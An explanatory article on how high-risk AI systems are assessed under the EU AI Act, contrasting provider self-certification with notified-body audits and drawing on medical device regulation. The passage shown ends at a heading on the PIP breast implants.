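# Third-party audit and self-certification of high-risk AI systems

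## What conformity assessment is and who can carry it out

Conformity assessment is the process of showing whether a product or system meets specified requirements. In the European Union, manufacturers must complete it before putting goods such as toys, lifts and heart valves on the market. The EU's 2024 AI Act extends this requirement to AI systems that can harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

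Suppose a company sells employers a CV-screening tool that compares each application with the job description and gives the recruiter a ranked list. An applicant ranked 400th will probably never reach a human reader. The Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, so someone has to confirm that the tool meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. The company could do this itself, since it knows the tool best, but it also has the most to gain from a favourable answer. The employer sees how the tool treats real applicants but seldom sees the data behind it. An outside assessor has no stake in the sale, but it needs access to the system, and the company it is assessing usually pays its fee.

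### Who assesses, and what they do

Assessment specialists distinguish these cases by the assessor's relation to the product. In a first-party assessment, the organisation that supplies the product checks it. In a second-party assessment, a customer or someone acting for the customer checks it. For example, a supermarket chain might run its own trials of the CV tool before signing a contract. A third-party assessor is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the product as a user. In the AI Act, the supplier is the "provider", the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The employer that uses the tool is the "deployer". A provider self-certifies when it assesses its own system and declares conformity on its own responsibility. The Act's term for this procedure is "internal control".

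For some products, EU law requires third-party assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out such assessments under a given law. Their independence has limits. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that legal scholars have criticised the use of private bodies that work under contract to the providers they assess. When the European Commission (2025) opened a consultation on the general rules for products, it gave the "inadequate practices of notified bodies" as one reason to revise those rules.

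Assessors of any kind can choose from several activities that everyday language doesn't clearly distinguish. Testing measures a characteristic by a set procedure. A tester could feed the CV tool thousands of paired applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and compare the scores. Inspection examines the product itself, with professional judgement where the requirement is a general one. An inspector might use the recruiter's screen to decide whether a person can really overrule the ranking. An audit gathers evidence about how an organisation works. The auditor asks for the company's written procedure for retraining the model and checks a few past releases for proof that staff followed it. In debates about AI, "third-party audit" usually means the whole of an independent assessment, including tests. Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, process or management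 system meets the requirements.

Accreditation applies to the assessors themselves. A national accreditation body attests that a laboratory or certification body is competent for a specific activity. Each member state has a single accreditation body, a non-profit public authority, according to Jacobs and colleagues, who work at the German one. Accreditation is the preferred way for a would-be notified body to prove its competence, but the state must still designate it separately.

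Each activity has its own international standard for the bodies that perform it, and the choice of standard affects what the assessor knows how to do. The association of Europe's accreditation bodies recommends the product-certification standard, ISO/IEC 17065, for bodies that carry out the AI Act's own third-party procedure. It does so because the procedure involves assessing the technical documentation, which describes a system's purpose, design, data, tests, risks and controls, as well as auditing the provider's quality management system (the documented procedures by which it designs, tests, monitors and corrects its products). For some procedures under other product laws, the association recommends the standard for management-system auditors, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and also requires specific product knowledge. Two properly accredited notified bodies may therefore have rather different skills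 for assessing the same AI component.

### How EU product law fits together

The AI Act takes most of this system from the New Legislative Framework, a 2008 package. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026) describes the framework's two main parts: a decision with model provisions for lawmakers to reuse in each product law, and a regulation on accreditation. The Commission counts 30 legal acts modelled on the framework. It also publishes a manual, the Blue Guide, which the accountants' institute ICAEW (2022) describes as not legally binding but key to interpreting the rules.

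Under this framework, legislators write requirements in general terms and leave the technical detail to standards. The AI Act, for instance, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. The European standardisation organisations then specify, at the Commission's request, what a manufacturer should do and measure. A standard becomes harmonised when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. A manufacturer may ignore the standard, but must then show by its own means that the product complies.

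Once the requirements are settled, the manufacturer compiles the technical documentation and completes the assessment procedure the law prescribes for its product. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. The manufacturer always signs the declaration and bears the legal responsibility, even where a notified body has issued a certificate.

For AI systems, the standards in this chain are still largely missing. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standardisation organisations missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management systems for AI providers, while the rest were still in development. A published standard creates the presumption of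 conformity only once it is cited in the Official Journal. If the standards do not arrive, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications" instead.

After a product goes on sale, national market surveillance authorities take over and can demand the documentation, test the product and order its withdrawal. If the provider certified itself, this may be the first time anyone outside the company and its customers looks at the evidence, so the frequency of checks matters, and it is low. Ashton reports that authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before, or about 46,000 products across the Union. The Commission has called market surveillance insufficient.

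Between April and June 2025, authorities examined toys and small electronic devices from outside the EU on four large online marketplaces. They found that 55% broke the rules, and laboratory tests found 84% dangerous. The authorities had chosen these goods because they expected problems, so neither figure describes products in general, let alone AI systems. But the results do show that a declaration can be far from accurate when nobody checks it. Software may well be harder to police than toys, because an inspector can buy a toy and take it apart, whereas bias in a CV tool only becomes visible across many applicants, in records that the provider and the employer hold.

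### What a CE mark tells a buyer

High-risk AI systems will carry the CE mark too. According to the Act's explanatory text, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 129*, the mark indicates that a system conforms to the Act and lets it move freely within the internal market. The mark is physical for a system inside a physical product and digital for one that exists only as software, like the CV tool. Users must be able to reach the digital mark easily through the interface, a machine-readable code or other electronic means.

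An employer who sees the CE mark knows that the provider claims to meet the AI Act and any other EU law that requires the mark for that product, and knows whom to hold to that claim. The mark does not mean that a public authority has examined or approved the tool. It also does not show how accurate the tool's rankings are, or whether a tool that its maker tested on applications for office jobs in Germany will work for warehouse jobs in Portugal. The mark does not cover employment equality law, because that law does not require one.

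Under Article 48 of the Act, in the text published by ai-act-law.eu, a notified body's identification number follows the CE mark if that body was responsible for the assessment. A bare "CE" therefore means that the provider assessed its own system. The CV tool will have a bare mark, because the Act assigns employment systems to internal control. An employer who wants an outside opinion has to arrange it separately, and a certificate from a private auditor, however thorough, does not replace the provider's own assessment. A number after the mark is better evidence than a bare mark, but how much better depends on what the notified body did.

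### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The Act classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is systems for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and biometric identification. The second is systems that are regulated products, or safety components of them, where the product needs a third-party assessment under its own law, as many medical devices do. The same core requirements apply to both groups and are meant to deal with risks that older product laws were not written to address. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law of July 2026, lists these risks as bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by third parties and lack of transparency.

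| Requirement | What the provider has to do | What it could mean for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat this throughout the system's life | Work out whether the tool marks down applicants with career breaks, and correct it |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine them for bias | Check whether records of past hires carry over the preferences of past recruiters |
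| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Compile the file set out in Annex IV before sale and keep it up to date | Describe the model, its data, its tests and their results |
| Logging (Article 12) | Build the system so that it records events automatically while it runs | Keep a trace of when the tool scored an application, and with which version |
| Transparency (Article 13) | Give deployers instructions that let them interpret the output and use it properly | State for which jobs and languages the rankings are reliable |
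| Human oversight (Article 14) | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Let the recruiter open, question and reverse a low ranking |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Reach an appropriate level of each and hold it over the system's life | Withstand applicants who hide keywords in white text |

The provider must also run a quality management system, which forms part of the assessment.

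Hardly any of these requirements have numerical thresholds. The phrase "sufficiently representative", for example, leaves open how representative is enough. Harmonised standards would normally settle such questions, or at least narrow them. Without standards, a self-certifying provider chooses its own thresholds and then reports that it has met them. An outside assessor would also have to choose thresholds and defend them, which weakens its position when a client disagrees.

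The shortage of standards is also the main reason none of these requirements binds providers yet. They were to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation moves the date to 2 December 2027, citing late standards and guidance and delays in setting up national authorities. For AI systems in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned.

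The amending regulation also exempts some systems already on the market. Once a provider has lawfully placed a single unit of a given type and model on the market before the cut-off, it may keep selling that type and model without certification until the design changes significantly. The exemption might last years for a system that stays the same, but it could be short for a CV tool that its maker rebuilds every few months.

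### Two sectors for comparison

There are no completed assessments under the AI Act to study, so the best available evidence comes from sectors that have done similar work for decades. The closest legal parallel is medical device regulation. For most devices above the lowest risk class, a notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system and examines technical documentation before the manufacturer may affix the CE mark. Many of these devices now contain AI, so the same assessment will also cover the AI Act's requirements. The sector also has a long record of which problems notified bodies catch or miss.

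Model validation in banking falls between self-certification and third-party audit, since it is mostly independent review inside the bank, backed by a public supervisor. Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default, and for some banks the results help determine how much capital they must hold against losses. People who did not build the model review it before use and periodically afterwards. They are usually bank employees in a unit separate from the developers, and the supervisor can examine their work and demand changes. These methods are easier to apply to AI than the institutions are, because a bank typically builds a model for its own use and loses money when the model is wrong, while the maker of a CV tool sells it to others and rejected applicants bear the consequences of its errors. Under internal control, the Act also does not require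 the person who checks the system to be someone other than the person who built it.

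## The two assessment routes in the EU AI Act

A provider that certifies its own system follows Annex VI of the AI Act. A provider that needs a notified body follows Annex VII or, if its AI is part of a regulated product, the procedure in the law covering that product. Annex VI has four short points. Annex VII is several times as long, mainly because it has to specify how much evidence the provider must give the notified body.

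### Internal control

The provider carries out all three checks in the procedure set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, which lists what the system must cover, from test procedures to incident reporting. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the Act's core requirements, from risk management to cybersecurity. It also verifies that the AI system's design and development process and the plan for monitoring it after sale are consistent with that documentation.

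The maker of the CV tool would start by going through Article 17 and might find that nobody has written down who approves a new model version. It would then read its own file against each requirement and decide whether its records of past applications are representative enough and its bias tests good enough. In the consistency check, it could find that the file describes last year's model, which the developers have since replaced.

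The provider doesn't have to send the results of its self-assessment to anyone. It signs the declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark without a notified body's number and, for most Annex III uses, enters the system in an EU database. It must keep the documentation for ten years in case an authority asks for it. The assessment produces no certificate that could expire, so it stands until a substantial modification requires a new one.

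Annex VI sets no minimum effort for the provider's self-assessment. It doesn't require the provider to repeat a test or write a report on the assessment. One company could spend three months on the checks and bring in outside testers, another could read through its own file in an afternoon, and both would sign the same declaration.

A provider may also conclude that a system for an Annex III use poses no significant risk of harm, and is therefore not high-risk and needs no assessment. It must document that conclusion before sale and register the system, although the European Parliament and Council shortened the registration entry in July 2026. National authorities can ask to see the reasoning. This exemption doesn't cover the CV tool, because the Act always treats a system that profiles people for an Annex III use as high-risk.

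### Assessment by a notified body

Annex VII splits the assessment into two parts, each with its own application. The *Annex VII* page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act sets out what each application must contain.

The application for the quality management system includes the documents that describe it, a list of the AI systems it covers, the technical documentation for each, and an account of how the provider keeps its procedures adequate. The provider also declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. This makes it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor, though a provider could presumably revise its file after a refusal and apply elsewhere. The notified body decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17 and sends the provider its conclusions and reasons.

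The provider files a separate application for the AI system itself, with the full technical documentation. Small companies and small mid-caps (companies slightly above that size) may use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. The notified body examines the file, asks for more evidence if needed, and issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate" if the system conforms. The certificate identifies the provider and the system and states the conclusions of the assessment and any conditions on the certificate's validity.

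If the system doesn't conform, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. A provider can fix many faults by correcting the design or running a missing test. But if the training data fail the Act's requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again, and the refusal must explain what was wrong with the data.

Under Article 44 of the Act, a certificate is valid for the period printed on it, which can be up to four years for Annex III systems and five years for AI in regulated products. The notified body can renew it after a reassessment, each time for up to the same maximum. Between assessments, the notified body audits the provider periodically to make sure it still applies its quality management system, and during these audits it may run more tests on systems it has certified. The provider must let the notified body into the premises where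 design, development and testing take place. Annex VII doesn't fix how often the audits take place.

### What a notified body may see and test

Annex VII allows the assessor to work from the provider's description of a system or from the system itself, but each further step toward examining the system directly needs a stronger justification.

A company that sells face recognition software to football stadiums for spotting banned fans in camera footage might report a low rate of false matches in its technical documentation. The notified body can check that figure against the underlying data. Annex VII gives it full access to the data used to train the model (training data), tune it (validation data) and measure its performance (testing data), where this is relevant and limited to what the assessment requires. Access may be remote, subject to security safeguards. An assessor could then see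 whether the test images include enough dark-skinned faces, or whether some people appear in both the training and the testing data, which would make the error rate look lower than it is.

The notified body can also require more evidence or further tests from the provider. If the provider's tests still don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". Annex VII doesn't require a notified body that finds the provider's results convincing to repeat any of the tests independently, so a system could be certified without anyone outside the provider having run it.

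Access to the model comes last. The notified body may obtain the trained model and its parameters, the numbers that training has set and that determine each output, only if all of the following hold:

- It needs them to assess whether the system meets the requirements.
- It has exhausted all other reasonable means, and these have proved insufficient.
- It makes a reasoned request.

EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets continues to apply to whatever it receives.

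For many questions, an assessor doesn't need the parameters. It can compare error rates between groups of fans by feeding in photographs and counting the mistakes. Parameters matter more for testing deliberate attacks. A banned fan might wear glasses with a printed pattern that makes the software mistake him for someone else. With the parameters, an assessor can calculate which small changes to an image alter the result most, instead of looking for such patterns by trial and error. The Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attacks of this kind, so some requests for the parameters will be justified. But the notified body first has to show that other methods failed, and to convince a paying client that would rather keep its model to itself. Annex VII doesn't provide a way to settle a disagreement about access, so the assessor's remaining option is presumably to refuse the certificate.

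Sometimes the provider doesn't have the parameters either, because it has built its product on another company's general-purpose model. Under Article 25, as amended in July 2026, the two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply, and breaches can now lead to fines. The article doesn't specify whether "technical access" includes parameters. If the supplier offers its model only through an interface, an assessor may well be limited to testing it from outside.

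### Which systems take which route

The European Commission's *Article 43*, in the same online guide, assigns systems to a procedure. Providers must use internal control for systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which cover critical infrastructure, education, employment (including CV screening), essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

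Credit scoring falls under essential services, so the provider assesses it too. A bank that builds a scoring model for its own use counts as the provider and certifies its own work. Under recital 58 of the Act, AI systems for calculating a bank's capital requirements are not high-risk, and banking supervisors examine them under banking law instead. A bank may use the same estimate of a customer's risk of default in both its lending decisions and its capital calculation. The lending use then brings the model under the AI Act even if the banking supervisor has already approved it after a demanding review, but for that use the model may need only self-certification.

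**Biometrics.** Point 1 of Annex III covers remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and some systems that sort people into categories by their physical features. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act, defines identification and verification separately. Remote identification compares people with a reference database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, as the stadium software does. Verification confirms one person's claimed identity, as when someone unlocks a phone with their face, and is not high-risk under point 1.

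A provider of a high-risk biometric system may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's common specifications, to demonstrate that the system meets the core requirements. It must use a notified body if neither standards nor common specifications exist, if it has applied a standard only in part or not at all, or if it has not applied common specifications that do exist. Where the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the notified body assesses only the restricted part.

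The Act therefore requires an outside assessment of biometric identification systems only when the standards are missing or the provider chooses not to follow them. Once a full set of standards is available and the stadium company follows it, the company can certify its own software, as the maker of the CV tool does.

If a biometric system is meant for law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities and has to go through Annex VII, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, and the provider can't choose a private one. For EU institutions, this role falls to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which already oversees how they handle personal data. This removes the commercial tie between assessor and provider, but the same authority must later supervise a system it has approved. The rule applies only to the notified-body procedure. Software that helps police judge whether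 a suspect is likely to reoffend falls under the law enforcement point of Annex III, so its provider self-certifies it, provided the use is legal.

AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and other regulated products follows the assessment procedure in the law for that product. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council rewrote this part of Article 43. The assessment must still cover the AI Act's core requirements, and the notified body still has the same access to data sets, tests and models as under Annex VII. The new text adds the AI quality management system and its regular surveillance. A provider may build these elements into the quality management system it already runs for its products.

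A product law that normally requires third-party assessment may still let manufacturers opt out of it. Toy makers, for instance, can assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards that cover all the safety requirements. The amended article allows such opt-outs for products with high-risk AI only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. It also makes clear that a high-risk AI component does not by itself require the use of a notified body. Medical device law has no such opt-out for diagnostic software in the higher risk classes.

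If a system is a regulated product and also has an Annex III use, such as a medical device that recognises emotions, the product procedure takes precedence. Machinery is no longer in this group. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission also has until 2 August 2027 to specify where other product laws already protect people well enough that parts of the AI Act need not apply. Until it does, a notified body for medical devices can't know exactly which AI requirements it will have to check.

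The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under the amended Article 75, it is also the sole supervisor of two categories of AI systems. The first covers systems whose provider, or a company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. This category has exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The second covers systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

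If such a system needs a third-party assessment before sale, the AI Office is responsible for that assessment. Under Article 75(1e), the Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. The Commission can withdraw the task at once from a body that performs it badly. The provider applies to the Commission and pays the notified body directly.

This arrangement will mostly concern biometric systems, since they are the only Annex III systems that can need a notified body. If an AI company sells a CV-screening tool based on its own language model, the AI Office will supervise the tool, but the company will still certify it alone. Where the arrangement does apply, the provider still pays the assessor, but the Commission appoints the assessor and can remove it for poor work. This should weaken the assessor's incentive to please the provider, though how much will depend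 on how closely the Commission checks the assessor's work.

Applied to four examples, the rules give the following results:

| System | Legal category | Who assesses it | What the provider obtains | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV screening | Annex III, point 4 | The provider | Its own declaration and a bare CE mark, with no expiry date | 2 December 2027 |
| Credit scoring of individuals | Annex III, point 5 | The provider, which may be the bank itself | Its own declaration and a bare CE mark, with no expiry date | 2 December 2027 |
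| Remote biometric identification in stadiums | Annex III, point 1 | A notified body; the provider may do it instead if it has fully applied the relevant standards or common specifications | With a notified body, a certificate for up to four years and a CE mark with the body's number | 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnostic software of a class that needs a notified body | Regulated product under medical device law | A notified body for medical devices | A certificate under medical device law, after an assessment that includes the AI requirements, and a CE mark with the body's number | 2 August 2028 |

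### Standards and notified bodies in late 2026

The only AI standard available so far, EN 18286, covers quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC, the two standardisation organisations that wrote it, announced its publication in July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The October date in the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline marks a further step. The Commission's decision citing the standard appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EN 18286 is therefore a harmonised standard, and providers can already rely on it.

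Companies can rely on prEN 18286 for only one part of the assessment. While the standard was still a draft, Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, expected it to create a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which covers quality management. For the maker of the CV tool, the standard defines a good quality management system, but not how accurate or unbiased the tool must be. It also doesn't help the stadium company avoid a notified body, because the choice in Article 43 depends on standards for the requirements on the AI system itself, and those were still in development in October. Smith also points out that ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, is not part of the harmonised set because the AI Office found that it didn't fully match the Act. A company certified under that standard therefore gains no presumption of conformity from it.

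Some providers can also meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products. If their system falls under that law and meets its essential requirements, the AI Act's requirement counts as met to the extent that the product's declaration of conformity covers it.

A draft standard for assessors, prEN 18285, lists assessment phases and the types of evidence needed for each requirement in the Act, according to VDE, a German organisation that sells testing and certification. If the final version keeps those lists, it could narrow the differences between notified bodies, each of which would currently have to decide for itself how much evidence is enough.

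The standards are still unfinished, so the people drafting them have considerable influence over what the law will mean in practice and, in biometrics, over who may self-certify. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

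The Act's rules on designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but national preparations are behind schedule, and it is unclear whether any member state had designated a body under the Act by early December 2026. Any designation would appear in NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies.

A body that applies for designation must state which kinds of AI it wants to assess, using codes that the amending regulation added as Annex XIV. Some codes refer to product laws or biometric uses, and others to technologies such as image processing, text processing and generative AI. To assess software that looks for tumours in scans, a body would probably need both the code for medical device law and the one for image processing. This should prevent a laboratory that understands pacemakers but not neural networks from using a single designation to assess both.

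Existing notified bodies for regulated products may temporarily assess the AI requirements under their current designation if the national authority has already checked that they meet the AI Act's conditions on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act itself by 28 January 2028. A body that covers several product laws applies only once, and some bodies can combine this application with their application under product law.

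In the explanatory part of the regulation, the European Parliament and Council describe the transitional power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, until the end of January 2028. The AI requirements for regulated products apply only from August 2028, so on that reading the power lapses before any manufacturer is obliged to use it. The article itself sets only a deadline for applying and doesn't settle what a notified body may do while its application is pending. Manufacturers of diagnostic software have good reason to ask now when their notified body intends to apply.

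### Why self-assessment is the default

In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission preferred self-assessment because regulation was at an early stage, the sector was innovating quickly, and expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to accumulate. Professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with the kind of risk that a recruitment or credit tool creates. The Commission planned to combine self-assessment before sale with strong enforcement afterwards, and it made an exception for remote biometric identification. Legislators kept self-assessment as the default, along with the Commission's reasoning, and the final Act describes the limit on third-party assessment as appropriate "at least in an initial phase".

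The EU's own data protection authorities disagreed. In a joint opinion of June 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked for third-party assessment before sale to be the general rule for high-risk AI. They argued that the risks of AI were not yet fully understood, and that outside assessment would strengthen legal certainty and confidence in these systems. The Commission had started from the same lack of knowledge but concluded that nobody was ready to audit high-risk AI.

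The critics' case has grown stronger since then in at least one respect. The Commission's plan relied on strict enforcement after sale and on standards that define compliance for providers, but market surveillance is limited and most of the standards are late. The people most at risk are also poorly placed to report problems, because a rejected applicant rarely learns why the CV tool ranked her low.

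Events have also supported the Commission's point about capacity. If the Act had required notified bodies for every Annex III system, providers of recruitment, credit and education tools would now depend on a designation system that is running late. They would face either a long queue or hurried assessments by people new to the work. But the self-assessment default helps to keep that capacity low, since a laboratory has little reason to hire specialists in hiring algorithms when no law obliges anyone to buy their services. An outside assessment is also only worth paying for if assessors find problems that providers miss, and the evidence on that is mixed (see "Whether independent auditors find more than self-assessors").

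The Commission can change the default without new legislation. Article 43(6) empowers it to extend the notified-body procedure, or parts of it, to any of the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents or reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, or six if either asks for an extension.

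The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. By the end of the first period, the rules for Annex III systems will have applied for only about 20 months. The Commission will also have trouble judging how well internal control works, because self-certifying providers don't report what they found or how thoroughly they checked. It will have to rely on providers' reports of serious incidents and on whatever checks market surveillance authorities happen to make. It may be more realistic for the Commission to extend only part of the procedure, for example by requiring a notified body to examine the training data and bias tests of recruitment tools and leaving the rest of the assessment to the provider.

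## How notified bodies audit medical devices

The EU has required outside assessment of riskier medical devices since the 1990s, so there is a long record of what assessors read, test and miss. The current rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Devices Regulation or MDR. A parallel regulation, the IVDR, covers laboratory tests on samples such as blood.

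### Risk class decides who assesses

The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. The manufacturer of a basic class I device, such as a wheelchair, assesses its own product and declares conformity, much as the maker of the CV tool will. If a class I device is sterile, measures something or is a reusable surgical instrument, a notified body checks only that aspect. From class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs a notified body.

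A separate rule, Rule 11, covers software. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is class IIa by default. It is class IIb if the resulting decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. All other software is class I, but the law firm Gleiss Lutz notes in *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* that virtually no medical device software qualifies for that class under the current wording.

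Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI product that marks suspected fractures on X-rays. A hip fracture that the software and the doctor both miss can shift until the patient needs an operation, so the company puts its product in class IIb. A notified body might argue for class III because frail patients sometimes die after a hip fracture. If the two can't agree, the national authority decides. The class matters because it also determines how many of the manufacturer's files the notified body has to read.

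| Class | Example | Who assesses | Technical files a notified body reads before certification | Can AI in the device be high-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, basic | Wheelchair | The manufacturer | None | No |
| I, sterile, measuring or reusable surgical | Surgical scissors | A notified body, for that aspect only | The relevant parts | Yes |
| IIa | Hearing aid | A notified body | At least one per category of devices | Yes |
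| IIb, except most implants | Fracture software | A notified body | At least one per generic device group | Yes |
| IIb implants (with some exceptions) and III | Breast implant | A notified body | Every file | Yes |

### From application to certificate

The company asks for a quotation from a notified body whose designation covers its type of device. Its application contains much the same documents as one under Annex VII of the AI Act. The notified body checks that the application is complete and that the device is in the right class, and the two sign a contract.

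For the quality-system audit, auditors visit the company's premises and compare its written procedures with what staff actually do. They might trace a hospital's complaint about missed wrist fractures through the records to see who investigated it, whether anyone revised the risk analysis, and which software version contained the correction. If a contractor labelled the training images, the auditors may visit the contractor too. The company has to correct any serious failings before it gets a certificate.

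Product specialists at the notified body read the technical documentation. They look for evidence that the device meets each of the EU Medical Device Regulation's safety and performance requirements, and check whether that evidence supports the company's claims. For example, if the instructions for a fracture-detection tool allow its use on children, the documentation must include results for children, because the growth plates in their bones can look like fractures. The reviewers can ask for more tests, but they mostly read reports of tests that the company ran or paid for.

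The file also contains the clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer collects and weighs the evidence that the device is safe and works in patients. For software, guidance from 2020 breaks this down into three questions:

- Does the output relate to the medical condition at all? For fractures on X-rays this is easy, since radiologists diagnose them that way every day.
- Does the software turn its input into the right output? The company can compare the software's marks with a reference diagnosis on images it did not use for training.
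- Does the output help with the patients it is meant for? Good evidence would be that emergency doctors find more fractures with the software than without it, and don't order many more needless scans.

The manufacturer may use published studies, data from an equivalent device or its own clinical investigation as clinical evidence. The MDR normally requires such an investigation for implants and class III devices, but not for class IIb software, where a study of stored images may be enough. The notified body's clinical reviewers examine the data and the reasoning and write their own assessment, but they don't run a trial and usually don't recalculate the results.

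People who took no part in the assessment then review it and decide whether to certify. A certificate lasts up to five years. The fracture software's certificate covers the company's quality management system for that group of devices. Only class III devices and most class IIb implants also get a certificate for the individual product's technical documentation.

### Full review and sampling

For class III devices and most class IIb implants, the notified body reads every technical file. For other class IIb devices, it must read at least one from each "generic device group" before it issues the certificate. A group contains devices with similar purposes or a common technology. For class IIa devices, the minimum is one file per category, which is broader than a group.

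The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of national authorities and chaired by the Commission, explains how to choose the files in its guidance 2019-13, which, like all MDCG guidance, isn't legally binding. Under this guidance, the notified body draws up a sampling plan and keeps reading files after it has issued the certificate (MDCG, 2019). The consultancy QbD Group, in *Revision of MDCG 2019-13 released*, gives the sampling share as 15% of the devices in each category or group. MedTech Europe (2025), the manufacturers' association, gives the same share for laboratory tests and adds that a notified body may lower it to 5%, with at least one file at each yearly visit.

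If the fracture software is the company's only product, there is nothing to sample, and the notified body reads its file before certification. A large imaging company with 40 class IIb programs in one group can get its certificate after the notified body reviews a single file. A 15% sample comes to six files, so the other 34 programs could carry the CE mark and the notified body's number although nobody there has read their documentation. A hospital can't tell from the number whether its program was among the six reviewed.

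Sampling makes sense if the files are likely to share faults, for example because one team used the same careless testing procedure for all of them. Good sampling also accounts for what the assessor hasn't seen. RISE, a Swedish notified body, says in *Surveillance and post-certification monitoring activities* that it chooses samples based on product category, class and which products it has yet to assess. But AI programs from the same team can fail for unrelated reasons. For example, finding that the wrist images used for one program are sound doesn't show that the spine images used for another are.

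### Where the AI Act joins the audit

The fracture software will need to meet the AI Act's requirements from August 2028, and the same notified body is supposed to check it against both the AI Act and the MDR in one procedure. MDCG (2025) and the AI Board, in which member states coordinate their work on the AI Act, explained how in their joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6. Being in a medical device makes AI high-risk only if a notified body has to assess the device, which depends on the device's class, and the AI Act doesn't raise that class. AI in a basic class I device is therefore not high-risk on this ground. Neither is software that a hospital develops and uses only in-house under the MDR's exemption, because no notified body assesses it.

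The manufacturer keeps one technical file for both laws, and a good part of the evidence overlaps. Device law already requires clinical data that represent the intended patients. The AI Act extends this requirement to the data that trained the model, so the reviewer of the fracture software would also ask which hospitals and X-ray machines the training images came from and which patients are missing from them. The Act also adds automatic logs, the radiologist's ability to understand and reject a mark, protection against manipulated training data, and risks to fundamental rights such as discrimination. Few device reviewers have had to assess risks to fundamental rights before. The methods for checking this evidence are in "Methods for checking technical documentation".

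Under MDCG guidance, sampling still applies when a device contains high-risk AI, so no outside body would review the AI documentation of the imaging company's 34 unsampled programs either. Annex VII of the AI Act has no provision for sampling, so a notified body may look less closely at a class IIb diagnostic program than at software that identifies banned football fans. The guidance predates the July 2026 amendments, but they kept the device procedure as the framework for the assessment.

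### Checks after certification

The notified body returns at least once a year to audit the quality management system and reads more files from its sampling plan. The maker of a class IIb device must also update a safety report every year with what it has learned from users. If the company plans a substantial change to its products or its quality management system, it must tell the notified body first. If the notified body checked a plan for specific changes in the original assessment, the company may not need a new assessment each time it makes one of them (see "Keeping an assessment valid when the system changes").

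Annex IX of the MDR requires auditors to make unannounced visits, at least once every five years, to the manufacturer's site and, where appropriate, to those of its suppliers and subcontractors. The auditors test a sample of finished devices, or one from the production line, against the technical documentation. For class III devices, the yearly surveillance must also include tests of essential parts or materials and, where appropriate, a check that the quantities of these the manufacturer made or bought match the number of finished devices.

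That is an oddly specific rule, and it has its origin in a fraud.

### The PIP breast implants

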